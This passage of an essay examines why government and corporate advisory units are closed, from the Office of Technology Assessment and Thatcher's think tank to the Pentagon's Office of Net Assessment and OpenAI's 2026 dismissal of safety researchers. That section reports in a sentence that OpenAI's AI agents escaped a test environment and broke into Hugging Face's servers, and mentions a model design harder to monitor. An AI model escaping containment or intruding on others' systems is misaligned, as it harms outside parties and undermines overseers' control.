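The office's rules made the problem worse. Congress had limited who could request studies, to keep the staff from being overwhelmed and the quality high, so the office was best known to committee chairs. In 1988 its board included the chairs of the Senate's energy and foreign relations committees and of the House's energy and science committees. They were excellent patrons while their party was in power. A few conservatives tried to end the office's funding in 1993 and failed. But the Democrats lost the chairmanships in the 1994 election. Blair says that about a third of the members were new, and that they neither knew what the office was nor cared. In 1995 the House did not even formally appoint its half of the board.

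Houghton, Weldon, Stevens and several other Republicans spoke up for the office, and Packard was the only member to argue against Houghton's amendment in the main House debate. The National Academy of Sciences and many scientific societies wrote letters of support. But most of the office's supporters admired its work and did not depend on it. A legislator who voted to close it would not lose a factory in the district or a service that voters used.

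Neutrality alone can't explain the closure either, because Congress kept other neutral advisers. The Congressional Research Service also avoids taking sides, but any member can use it, and it answers about half a million questions a year. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, had a role in making laws. Bimber's argument is most convincing when combined with the restrictions on requests, because the office was neutral and most members had also never used it.

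Gibbons warned in 2005 that a revived office would not be safe if its studies "repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests". Blair doubts that this is why Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when members of both parties still worked together in committees, but thinks a new office could well be closed for that reason now.

The difference matters for anyone designing a new office. If Blair is right, it should help to serve every member, work faster and build wider support before control of Congress next changes. If the main danger is the one Gibbons described, a more useful office might be at greater risk, because more people would read its unwelcome findings. The evidence from 1995 favours Blair. Packard praised the staff as "good, solid professionals", and Hollings noted that nobody in the Senate debate had criticised the quality of their work. But people who resented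 the findings might have chosen to talk about duplication instead.

### Three decades in law without money

The office still exists legally because Congress cut off its money without repealing the 1972 act that created it. The 1995 spending act mentioned the "abolition" of the office and gave instructions for disposing of its computers and records, but left the office's powers and duties in the legal code. Repeal would have taken another bill, and Congress had little reason to spend time on one once the staff had left.

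This makes a revival legally simple. Congress could provide money and appoint a new board, which would choose a director, who would then hire staff. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might also want to state clearly that it intends to revive the office, because the 1995 act used the word "abolition". A revival has been much harder politically, as the main attempts show.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
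|---|---|---|
| 2001 | House bill authorising $20 million a year, with 87 cosponsors | No action after referral to a subcommittee |
| 2003 | Similar House bill, with 65 cosponsors | No action after referral to a subcommittee |
| 2007 | Senate bill authorising $25 million a year | No action after referral to a committee |
| 2011 and 2014 | House amendments providing $2.5 million | Rejected |
| 2016 | House amendment providing $2.5 million | Rejected, 179 to 223 |
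| 2017 | House amendment providing $2.5 million | Rejected |
| 2018 | House amendment to restart the office | Rejected |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House's spending bill | Passed by the House, left out of the final act |
| 2019 | Bills in both chambers to rename the office and widen access to it | No action after referral to committees |
| 2020 | House select committee's recommendation to re-establish and restructure the office | Left out of the resolution that the House passed in March |

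Before 2011, supporters proposed bills to fund the office at close to its old budget. They then asked for about an eighth of that budget and still lost. In 2016 they won 179 votes, 41 fewer than Houghton had won in 1995, perhaps partly because most members by then had never worked with the office.

Party control explains only some of these results. The House rejected the amendments of 2011 to 2018 under Republican majorities and passed the $6 million under a Democratic one. But when Democrats controlled both chambers in 2007, the Senate Appropriations Committee decided against a separate body because of "budget constraints".

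The 2019 bills came closest to fixing the weakness that Blair describes. They would have let any member request a study and allowed staff to give quick briefings without the board's approval. They would also have required the board to meet at least once a year to hear what ordinary members wanted. The latest attempt, the House bill of October 2026 that Will reported on, specifies no funding.

### The work moves to the auditors

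One reason for the lack of urgency was that Congress had found a partial replacement. In 2001 it told its audit agency to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. The agency studied the use of fingerprints and other biometric data at the border and published its report in November 2002. Congress set aside $2.5 million for such work in 2008. In 2019 the agency created a separate science and technology team with 49 staff and planned to expand it to as many as 140.

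The audit agency published 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year, with none from 2006 to 2009 or from 2012 to 2014. The old office published 20 to 30 reports a year once it was mature. Counting reports is a crude comparison, and the audit agency also did other technical work for Congress, but for most of this period it was clearly not a full substitute for the old office.

Critics also doubted that auditors were suited to the job. Auditors mostly examine what a programme has already done, whereas people assessing a technology have to consider what might happen and what Congress could do about it. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, complained in 2018 that the agency's reports offered few policy options. Blair says the agency has not reproduced the old office's strengths, such as its peer review and access to outside advisers, though he would support rebuilding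 the office's function inside an existing agency.

The audit agency's technology assessment work nevertheless lasted, though its legal basis was much weaker than the old office's. As of 2020 Congress had not passed a specific statute for this work, relying instead on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. But the agency's team had money and was producing reports, which the Office of Technology Assessment, despite its detailed statute, could not do without funding. Being part of a large agency that Congress needs for other reasons may also keep a small team from becoming a symbol, because closing the team would not let anyone claim to have abolished an agency.

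The replacement made a revival harder. In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how to run government, to study the scientific advice Congress receives. The Academy's panel recommended strengthening the audit agency and creating a small advisory office. It did not evaluate reviving the old office because it thought Congress had already chosen the auditors. One panel member, Michael McCord, told a House committee that after Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive the office, it was a serious question whether a revived one would have enough support to last.

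### The agency that came back

The Administrative Conference of the United States also lost its funding in 1995. It is a small federal agency that studies how other agencies make rules and decide cases, and recommends improvements. Congress gave it $1.5 million in 2009, and it resumed work in 2010. By 2019 it was receiving $3.1 million a year.

The Administrative Conference restarted 15 years after it was defunded, and a few differences from the technology office may explain why. It was cheap, and its subject, administrative procedure, rarely makes headlines. It also had supporters whom both parties respected. In 2004, the conservative Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, a former chairman of the conference, and his liberal colleague Stephen Breyer testified in its favour. Congress renewed its authorisation that year but didn't fund it for another five years. The technology office had distinguished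 supporters too, but by then Congress was already paying its auditors to do some of the office's work.

A single comparison can't show how much each difference mattered, but cost is unlikely to be the full explanation. In 2011 the House refused to give the Office of Technology Assessment $2.5 million, only $1 million more than Congress had given the conference two years earlier.

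## What happens to a unit when the leader it serves changes?

The Office of Technology Assessment served so many people that few of them needed it. Some governments have instead set up a small staff that works for one leader. The staff has direct access to that leader and can say unwelcome things in private. But it depends on that one person to fund it, give it questions and listen to its answers, and other officials have little reason to defend it.

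Britain's Central Policy Review Staff and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment worked on roughly these terms. The first lasted 12 years, and the second lasted just over 51 before it closed in 2025. Both continued after the leaders who created them had left office, so a unit can survive a change of leader.

### A think tank for the British cabinet

Edward Heath, a Conservative prime minister, created the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971 and put it in the Cabinet Office, which serves ministers as a group. It grew out of a 1970 white paper that promised "better analysis of policy" and clearer priorities, according to The Critic. Part of its job was to spot problems early, and people soon called it the Think Tank.

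The staff was meant to advise the whole cabinet, but most ministers took only a half-hearted interest, and it came to rely on the prime minister more than it had wanted. A minister who runs a large department already has experts, and a central think tank is likely to question that department's plans. A prime minister has no large department and so needs the help more.

Heath lost office in March 1974, but the think tank grew under the Labour prime ministers who followed. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, gives estimates of its yearly cost based on staff numbers, so they measure its size and not its influence.

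| Financial year | Prime minister | Cost in 1983 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | Heath | £791,000 |
| 1973–74 | Heath | £835,000 |
| 1975–76 | Harold Wilson | £1,017,000 |
| 1978–79 | James Callaghan | £1,040,000 |
| 1979–80 | Margaret Thatcher | £788,000 |
| 1982–83 | Margaret Thatcher | £1,109,000 |

Wilson also gave the think tank a rival. In 1974 he founded the Policy Unit in his own office to complement the think tank's independent studies with political and tactical advice, according to The Independent's *A powerful fiefdom*. The two could coexist as long as a prime minister wanted both kinds of advice, but the Policy Unit's members worked for the prime minister alone.

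In 1977 the think tank made enemies with a review of Britain's representation overseas. It proposed closing diplomatic posts, merging the diplomatic service with the home civil service and abolishing the British Council, which promotes British culture abroad. Diplomats fought the review, and the government rejected its main proposals. Diplomats still resented the think tank when Callaghan left office, though there is little sign that their anger caused its closure six years after the review.

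### Thatcher's four years with the think tank

Thatcher knew the think tank well. She had sat in Heath's cabinet when he created it, and she kept it for four years after becoming prime minister in 1979. Its cost fell by about a quarter in her first year, then rose to its highest level ever.

The catalogue of papers from Thatcher's office in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013) shows how she lost patience with the think tank. At the end of 1981 its director sent her a work programme she had requested to help develop the government's strategy for the next five years. By September 1982 her economic adviser, Alan Walters, was telling her that nearly all the proposals in its study of unemployment had appeared before. She was also unhappy with its proposals on trade unions and pensions, and criticised its report on state monopolies. In November she wrote that "for what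 they are doing, they have far too many staff."

The Policy Unit encouraged these doubts. It advised her on how to respond to the think tank's study of the unions and wrote a minute on the think tank's shortcomings. The criticism may have been fair, but it came from a competitor with closer access to her.

The most damaging episode began in September 1982, when the think tank gave the cabinet a paper with options for large long-term cuts in public spending, including replacing the tax-funded National Health Service with private insurance and ending state funding for universities. Many ministers were appalled. A briefing for Thatcher that month, apparently referring to this paper, said the staff's morale was "probably bruised by the mauling their paper received at Cabinet". Someone then leaked the options to The Economist, and Thatcher had to promise her party conference that the health service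 was safe.

Heath had created the think tank to set out unpopular long-term choices. But such candid advice depends on privacy. Once the paper was public, voters could mistake an option for a policy, and Thatcher suffered politically.

Margaret Thatcher won a large majority in the election of 9 June 1983. On 27 June she told Parliament that the Central Policy Review Staff, the government's think tank, would close at the end of July because others now did its work. She cited the long-term planning that departments had built up, the Cabinet Office secretariat's larger role in preparing ministers' discussions, ministers' special advisers, and the Policy Unit. The think tank's chief scientist stayed on as an adviser to her and the Cabinet Office.

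These reasons are only partly convincing. The Policy Unit was already nine years old, and two earlier prime ministers had kept both bodies. Departmental planners also can't easily replace a central staff whose job includes comparing one department's programme with another's. In November 1982 a Cabinet Office minute to Thatcher's office had argued for "a central capacity" to make such comparisons.

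The think tank's successor, the Policy Unit, was more clearly the prime minister's own. Some of the think tank's staff joined it, and its members shadowed departments in selected areas, according to *Filling the hole in the centre* (2024), a British government history. David Willetts, who worked there, said its functions included commenting on departments' papers for the prime minister and being "a small creative think tank". Some long-range thinking may therefore have survived, but the cabinet no longer had a think tank of its own.

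### Andrew Marshall's four decades

The Office of Net Assessment had a narrower subject. A net assessment compares the strengths and weaknesses of the United States and a military rival, and how these are changing. As well as studying weapons, Andrew Marshall, the founding director, drew on history, economics and the study of culture to understand how a rival might behave.

The office began in 1973 with an agreement between Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025). The office sent its findings directly to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that other officials could not block or weaken them. "We're here to inform, not to please," Marshall told his staff of only about a dozen.

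Marshall ran the office from November 1973 until January 2015, under eight presidents. The Pentagon got a new defence secretary about every three years between the office's creation and its closure. A 20-year forecast would therefore be tested six or seven secretaries later, long after the one who had asked for it had left. Marshall was still there to explain the office to each new secretary and could point to its past work.

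Secrecy probably helped too. Some of the office's studies "went to only one or two consumers", according to the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). Studies with so few readers are less likely to leak and embarrass a secretary, but few people can then explain what the office is good for.

### The attempt to demote it

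In 2013 the Pentagon considered closing the office. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel on 10 October that abolishing it would be "a serious error", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Keep Net Assessment Office Open*. Six former defence secretaries, including Robert Gates and Harold Brown, also asked Hagel to preserve it.

Hagel kept the office but announced that it would report to the under secretary for policy. The move would have ended the office's direct access to the secretary while leaving it dependent on his goodwill. It would also have put the analysts under an official whose policies they might need to question. In January 2014, legislators from both parties responded with a bill to keep the office independent, as Intelligence Community News' *Bill to require independent Office of Net Assessment in Pentagon introduced*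 describes.

The Senate version, *To establish the Office of Net Assessment within the Department of Defense* (2014), would have had the office's head report to the secretary in person, let the head send the secretary views without anyone's approval, and given the office a separate line in the budget. But the secretary would still have chosen the head, and the bill set no fixed term or limits on dismissal. Its sponsors were protecting the office more from officials below the secretary than from the secretary.

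The Senate bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB1906* (2014), but the proposal moved into the yearly defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives (2014) included a section on the office in its version that May. The U.S. Congress then included a section titled "Office of Net Assessment" in the final act, which became law on 19 December 2014, a decade before the office was closed. Marshall retired about two weeks after the act was signed.

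### Closed within seven weeks

Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded Marshall. Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, reportedly wanted the office to study near-term threats as well as distant ones. Baker ran it for almost ten years, including all of President Trump's first term, so the change to a Republican administration did not by itself end the office.

Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in late January 2025. On 7 February Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had been investigating the office for years, wrote to Hegseth to question whether it was still necessary. He asked for its net assessments and for information on the last decade of its contracts. Hegseth ordered the office closed on 13 March, less than seven weeks into the job. He had little time to find out for himself what the office did well, while a detailed account of its alleged failings was already available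 to him.

Breaking Defense reported that the order sent civilian staff to other "mission critical positions" and returned military staff to their services. The reported terms did not mention the 2014 law. *Key Officials* (2026), a list by the Pentagon's historians, attributes the closure to "administrative action" and does not mention the law either.

Hegseth's request for a plan to rebuild the office may have made the order easier to defend, because a pause for restructuring is more plausibly consistent with a law about the office than permanent abolition is. Whether he had this in mind is unknown. In any case, the law did not stop the order from taking effect.

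### Was the office still worth having?

Critics accused the office of wasting money and neglecting its main task. It paid Stefan Halper, a professor, about $1 million for four studies between 2012 and 2016. The Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence that Halper had made the trips or met the people described in the plans for the work, according to Fox News (2025). One contract paid a fixed price for the finished study and did not require travel receipts, so the finding is better evidence of lax supervision than of fraud. The $1 million was only about 1% to 2% of what the office would have spent over those five years at its 2025 budget. The contracts drew so much attention partly because Halper was an FBI informant in the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign.

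The complaints about the office's work are more serious. Adam Lovinger, an analyst there, wrote in 2016 that people had called its contractors' studies "derivative" and "college-level", and that one contained text copied from a World Bank report. Fox News reported that the office had failed to produce classified net assessments for years. If so, its earlier achievements were a poor reason to leave it alone. Others complained that it had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which is an odd criticism of an office created to look decades ahead, but a secretary in the middle of two wars might reasonably have wanted more help with them.

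The office's defenders point first to its work on China in the 1990s. Its analysts concluded that China wanted the means to overturn the existing international order, while many in Washington expected China to settle into it. The office also ran thousands of war games and paid for risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, thought it strange to close the office during a rivalry that resembled the Cold War.

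RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that splitting up the team would make the United States more likely to misjudge China. It calls the closure "a major win for China", which seems too strong, because American intelligence agencies and the military services also study China's forces. A better argument against the closure is that it removed a team that had its own method and was free to disagree.

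The China forecast is impressive, but it was picked out with hindsight. A fair assessment would also count the forecasts that failed, which is hard for outsiders to make because most of the office's work is secret. The defenders' best examples come from Marshall's time, while the critics' evidence mostly dates from his last years and after, so the office could have been excellent in 1995 and in need of reform by 2016.

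Even so, Hegseth's way of reforming the office put its most useful asset, an experienced team, at risk. He ordered the staff reassigned and the contracts cancelled before he had a plan for what would replace them.

### What came back

The office returned in October 2025 with a smaller budget. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* cites a Washington Post report of 24 October headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". The historians' list names no director after Baker, which supports the claim that the office was downgraded.

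By late 2026, the Pentagon had an Office of Net Assessment again, but apparently a weaker one. It is unclear how many analysts work there or what they have produced. The result looks similar to Hagel's 2013 plan, which would also have kept the office but lowered its standing.

### What a new leader inherits

A new leader can see a unit's salaries in the budget and hear about its mistakes from its critics, but its benefits are harder to discover. They may consist of a question the last leader asked, a private answer and a better decision as a result. The more private the advice, the less of this anyone writes down. The candour and secrecy that make a unit useful to one leader also make it hard for the next to see why it exists.

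The unit also has to earn the new leader's trust from scratch. The old leader can remember earlier unwelcome reports that proved right, but a new leader may take the first one as a sign of incompetence or opposition. Earning trust is especially hard for a long-range unit, which may take years to produce anything the new leader can check.

This mechanism explains the American closure better than the British one. Hegseth was new to the job and acted almost at once, whereas Thatcher had known the think tank for 12 years. British ministers have tended to abolish agencies that their predecessors created, and Heath had created the think tank, but Thatcher had kept it for a whole parliament. She seems to have closed it because she disliked its recent work and preferred other advisers, and her election victory gave her a convenient moment.

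Changes of leader were also common and usually harmless. The think tank went through three changes of prime minister, and the Office of Net Assessment went through 17 changes of defence secretary, counting Donald Rumsfeld's second term separately. Only one of those 20 changes, Hegseth's arrival, led to closure within a year. Since the Office of Net Assessment is well known partly for lasting so long, 1 in 20 is probably too low for units in general. But the count fits the wider finding that a hostile new president raises the chance that an agency will end, though not enough to make it likely. A new leader reconsiders whether to keep a unit, and the decision depends heavily on who else speaks up.

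### Why the Pentagon office lasted longer

Part of the difference is constitutional. Thatcher could disband the think tank without a law. She consulted her cabinet colleagues, and Parliament could only ask her why. A US defence secretary has to deal with Congress, which controls the Pentagon's budget and writes laws about its organisation.

The units also bothered different people. The British think tank recommended cuts to the programmes of the ministers it was supposed to advise. The Office of Net Assessment mainly studied foreign armed forces, and although its conclusions could threaten a service's favourite weapons, it rarely had to tell a defence secretary's colleagues to give up their budgets. It also faced no close equivalent of the Policy Unit, a rival source of advice close to the prime minister.

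Marshall's long tenure also mattered. The think tank had four heads in 12 years, so none could build the authority or following that Marshall had. People who had worked with him went on to senior jobs elsewhere and continued to defend the office. This following had limits, as two of the office's most prominent defenders in 2025 came from the same organization. Mahnken was president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, and Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of Marshall's staff, was a past president.

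The role of Congress is the best supported of these explanations because of what happened in 2013 and 2014, when former defense secretaries vouched for the office to the current one and legislators from both parties backed them with a bill. In 2025 the parties no longer agreed. Grassley, a senior member of Hegseth's party, greeted the closure with "Praise the Lord", while Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it "shortsighted".

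## When does unwelcome analysis get treated as disloyalty?

Part of the hostility to the Office of Net Assessment came from a suspicion that it had worked against Donald Trump, because one of its contractors had been an FBI informant in the investigation of his 2016 campaign. Leaders have closed other units and dismissed their staff on similar suspicions. They usually give another reason in public, such as efficiency, poor work or a broken rule. That reason is often partly true, so it is hard to tell how much the suspicion mattered.

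### Nixon's science advisers

The President's Science Advisory Committee was a group of outside scientists, many of them professors, who advised the White House part-time. No statute protected the committee. The Congressional Research Service dates it to 1956, but President Eisenhower gave it a place in the White House in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

Some current and former members of the President's Science Advisory Committee publicly opposed Richard Nixon. In 1969 several criticised Safeguard, his planned defence against nuclear missiles, and the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to block it. The same year Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, chaired a panel that advised the government to stop funding a supersonic airliner. Nixon backed the airliner anyway and kept the panel's report secret. Garwin testified against the airliner in 1970, and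 Congress cut off its funding in 1971.

Garwin compared himself to a lawyer with several clients. He thought a part-time adviser could help both Congress and the president, as long as he kept what he learned in confidence to himself. The comparison would not have reassured the White House, because a lawyer does not normally argue against a client in the same case. A president who expects an adviser to testify against him will probably ask that adviser fewer questions.

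After his re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the customary resignations of the President's Science Advisory Committee's members and appointed no replacements. In January 1973 he sent Congress a plan to abolish the Office of Science and Technology, which had supported the committee, and give its duties to the head of the National Science Foundation. He said he was streamlining the White House and that government departments now had enough scientific expertise. The same plan abolished the White House bodies for emergency planning and space, which supports his explanation. But a committee of part-time professors cost very little, so efficiency is a poor reason for ending it. Historians usually give more weight to the scientists' public opposition to his policies.

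In 1976 Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy by statute, with a director whom the Senate must confirm. The office, which still exists, restored the president's scientific staff but not the independent outsiders, because a full-time director works for the president and is unlikely to testify against him. Congress also provided for a committee of outside advisers that year, but the committee did not last. The current President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology dates from 1990.

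### Venezuela and the Global Trends reports

The US National Intelligence Council writes assessments that combine the views of the country's intelligence agencies. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, arguing that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In April the council concluded that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing it. FBI analysts partly disagreed because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate to the United States.

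Newspapers reported the main finding before the government released the document in early May. About a week later, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials told reporters that whistleblowers had accused Collins of undermining the administration. Democrats replied that analysts would now think their jobs depended on pleasing the president.

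The best evidence about motive comes from emails, reported by the New York Times, in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff asked the analysts to rework the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or Trump. His defenders said he only wanted more context about migration. An official can reasonably ask for more context, but how opponents might use a finding doesn't affect whether it is right.

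In August 2025 Gabbard also closed the council's Strategic Futures Group, which Langan-Riekhof had once run, as part of a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40%. The group wrote *Global Trends*, a public report published every four years since 1997 that looked about two decades ahead. Gabbard's office said a draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities.

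These are two different complaints. Other analysts could check whether the draft broke professional standards by reading it, but Gabbard's office did not publish it with the accusation. Conflict with the president's priorities is weaker grounds for closing a group that makes forecasts, because a forecast can be accurate and still suggest that a policy will fail. In Gabbard's defence, analysts must choose which trends to include, and their political views can influence that choice even if no statement is false.

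### Why dissent looks like sabotage

A leader who receives a critical report sees the criticism but not the motive. A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows how much the leader can infer about the motive.

Suppose a principal has 100 analysts, 10 of whom are opponents who want the principal to fail. When asked to review the principal's favourite programme, 90% of the opponents and 50% of the loyal analysts write critical findings. That makes 9 critical reports from opponents and 45 from loyal analysts. An analyst who writes one therefore has about a 17% chance (9 in 54) of being an opponent, up from 10%, but five out of six critics are loyal.

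If one of the critics leaks the report, and opponents are ten times as likely to leak as loyal analysts, the odds that the leaker is an opponent rise from 1:5 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. Suspicion is then reasonable, but a principal who dismisses everyone in this position will be wrong a third of the time.

The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions: the share of opponents at the start and how much likelier they are to leak.

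| Share of opponents | After a critical finding | After a leak, if opponents are ten times as likely to leak | After a leak, if they are twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 67% | 29% |
| 30% | 44% | 89% | 61% |

A factor of ten is probably too high in an organisation that ignores internal warnings. Some people leak only after they have told their manager, then their manager's manager, and seen nothing change. They may be more committed to the organisation than colleagues who kept quiet. If many leakers are like this, a leak is much weaker evidence of disloyalty.

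The calculation also assumes that the principal knows who leaked. Suppose instead that one person on a team of one opponent and nine loyal analysts has leaked, but nobody knows who. If the opponent is again ten times as likely to leak as each loyal analyst, the chance that the opponent did it is only 10 in 19, or 53%. Closing the whole team would punish nine people who leaked nothing.

The principal's confidence matters too. A principal who is sure the programme is sound might expect only 10% of loyal analysts to criticise it, instead of 50%. The same critical finding would then raise suspicion from 10% to 50%, even without a leak. Overconfident principals are therefore the most likely to see criticism as disloyalty, although they need it most.

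None of this shows whether the finding is correct. Opponents can be right, and for many decisions, having someone else check the analysis would be more useful than investigating the person who wrote it.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They argued that the models used a lot of energy and absorbed biases from their training text. Google was already using such models in its search engine. In November managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

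Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. Google responded in early December by accepting her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said Timnit Gebru's paper overlooked recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that she had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. Her colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Dean's criticism may have been fair, but researchers normally fix a missing citation by adding it.

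More than 2,000 employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had searched her work email for evidence about Gebru's treatment. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. The team continued under new management. Within three months, the dispute had shifted from the quality of a paper to the handling of information. OpenAI gave the same kind of reason for three dismissals in 2026.

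### OpenAI and the three researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, to investigate. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had access for six days, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). METR's report came out in late August.

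About a month later OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, and the three published their side a week later. Their accounts appear in a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in posts quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026).

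| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details |
| Balesni | The same investigation, and a joint effort by AI companies to keep models easy to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
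| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company has published few details. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan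 Greenblatt, then at Redwood.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence by themselves. Someone hiding a leak would use them, but so might anyone who worries about security, as many people who study dangerous AI do. Greenblatt's employer was also one of the two groups that OpenAI had invited to examine its records. The messages would matter much more if OpenAI showed that they contained information the researchers weren't allowed to share. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

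Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source for The Information's 1 September article about a supposed new design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their work to get companies to limit such designs. If so, they had a reason not to leak the story, though this doesn't prove that they didn't.

A bigger disagreement is whether the rules were clear. The three say they followed the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be right, since a company can have clear general rules about sensitive information and still leave staff unsure how the rules apply to an evaluator it has invited in.

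METR's role is also uncertain. Forlini writes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR in its statement to Fortune. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator (the wording is NPR's paraphrase), which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment. Wang's case seems to be about something else, so the three dismissals may not have had a single cause.

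OpenAI's leaders had some reason to think they had opponents on the safety side. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, took part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI later fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Sutskever ally who had worked on the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says, as summarised in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, that he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding the board's resignation and had written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity. That is only his side, but it shows how management can regard someone as a leaker when his colleagues see him as a critic.

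The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, and in mid-November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, although it can redact confidential information from their reports.

The grounds for the dismissals are still in dispute. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

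### What set off the suspicion?

The cases have less in common than the word "disloyalty" suggests.

| Case | Open dissent beforehand | Leak | Contact with outsiders | Unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | Yes, before Congress | Not central | Congress | The airliner and missile defence were bad ideas |
| Heads of the National Intelligence Council | No | Yes, by an unknown person | Not central | Venezuela was probably not directing the gang |
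| Strategic Futures Group | No | Not central | Not central | Unpublished draft forecast |
| Timnit Gebru | Yes, inside the company | Not central | Academic co-authors | Language models had neglected risks |
| OpenAI researchers | Not central | The researchers deny one | METR and Redwood | No single finding |

Analysis can be treated as disloyalty without a leak or public dissent. The findings come closest to a common cause, but OpenAI says it agrees with its former researchers' main recommendations.

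In most of these cases, someone outside the leader's control could use the analysis against a commitment the leader had already made. Garwin's testimony helped opponents of an airliner Nixon had endorsed. The intelligence assessment could help people fighting deportation in court, and Gebru's paper could help critics of Google's search engine. In OpenAI's case, METR's report gave regulators and the public details of an embarrassing hack. This pattern would also explain why secrecy seems to have protected the Office of Net Assessment for so long. The Strategic Futures Group fits less well because its draft was a broad forecast, not aimed at one decision.

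These cases are not a fair sample, because they are well known for ending badly. OpenAI offers some evidence that open dissent can be safe. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 of its employees signed a petition on slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and there is no sign that the company fired them for it. This fits both OpenAI's claim that it does not punish people for speaking out and the researchers' belief that close contact with outsiders got them into trouble. Talking to an evaluator can reveal what happened inside the company, not just an employee's opinion.

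Open dissent does not always lead to action. The House Democrats' letter says that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to meet the release dates. Employees who get an answer like that must either drop the subject or take it to someone else.

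### When is it fair to demand secrecy?

Leaders need some privacy while they are deciding. Advisers will not set out unpopular options if they expect to read about them in a newspaper, as happened to Thatcher's think tank in 1982. Nixon could fairly expect Garwin not to publish the panel's report while he was considering it. The case for secrecy was weaker once Nixon had decided and was asking Congress to pay for the airliner, because Congress needed to know what the government's experts thought.

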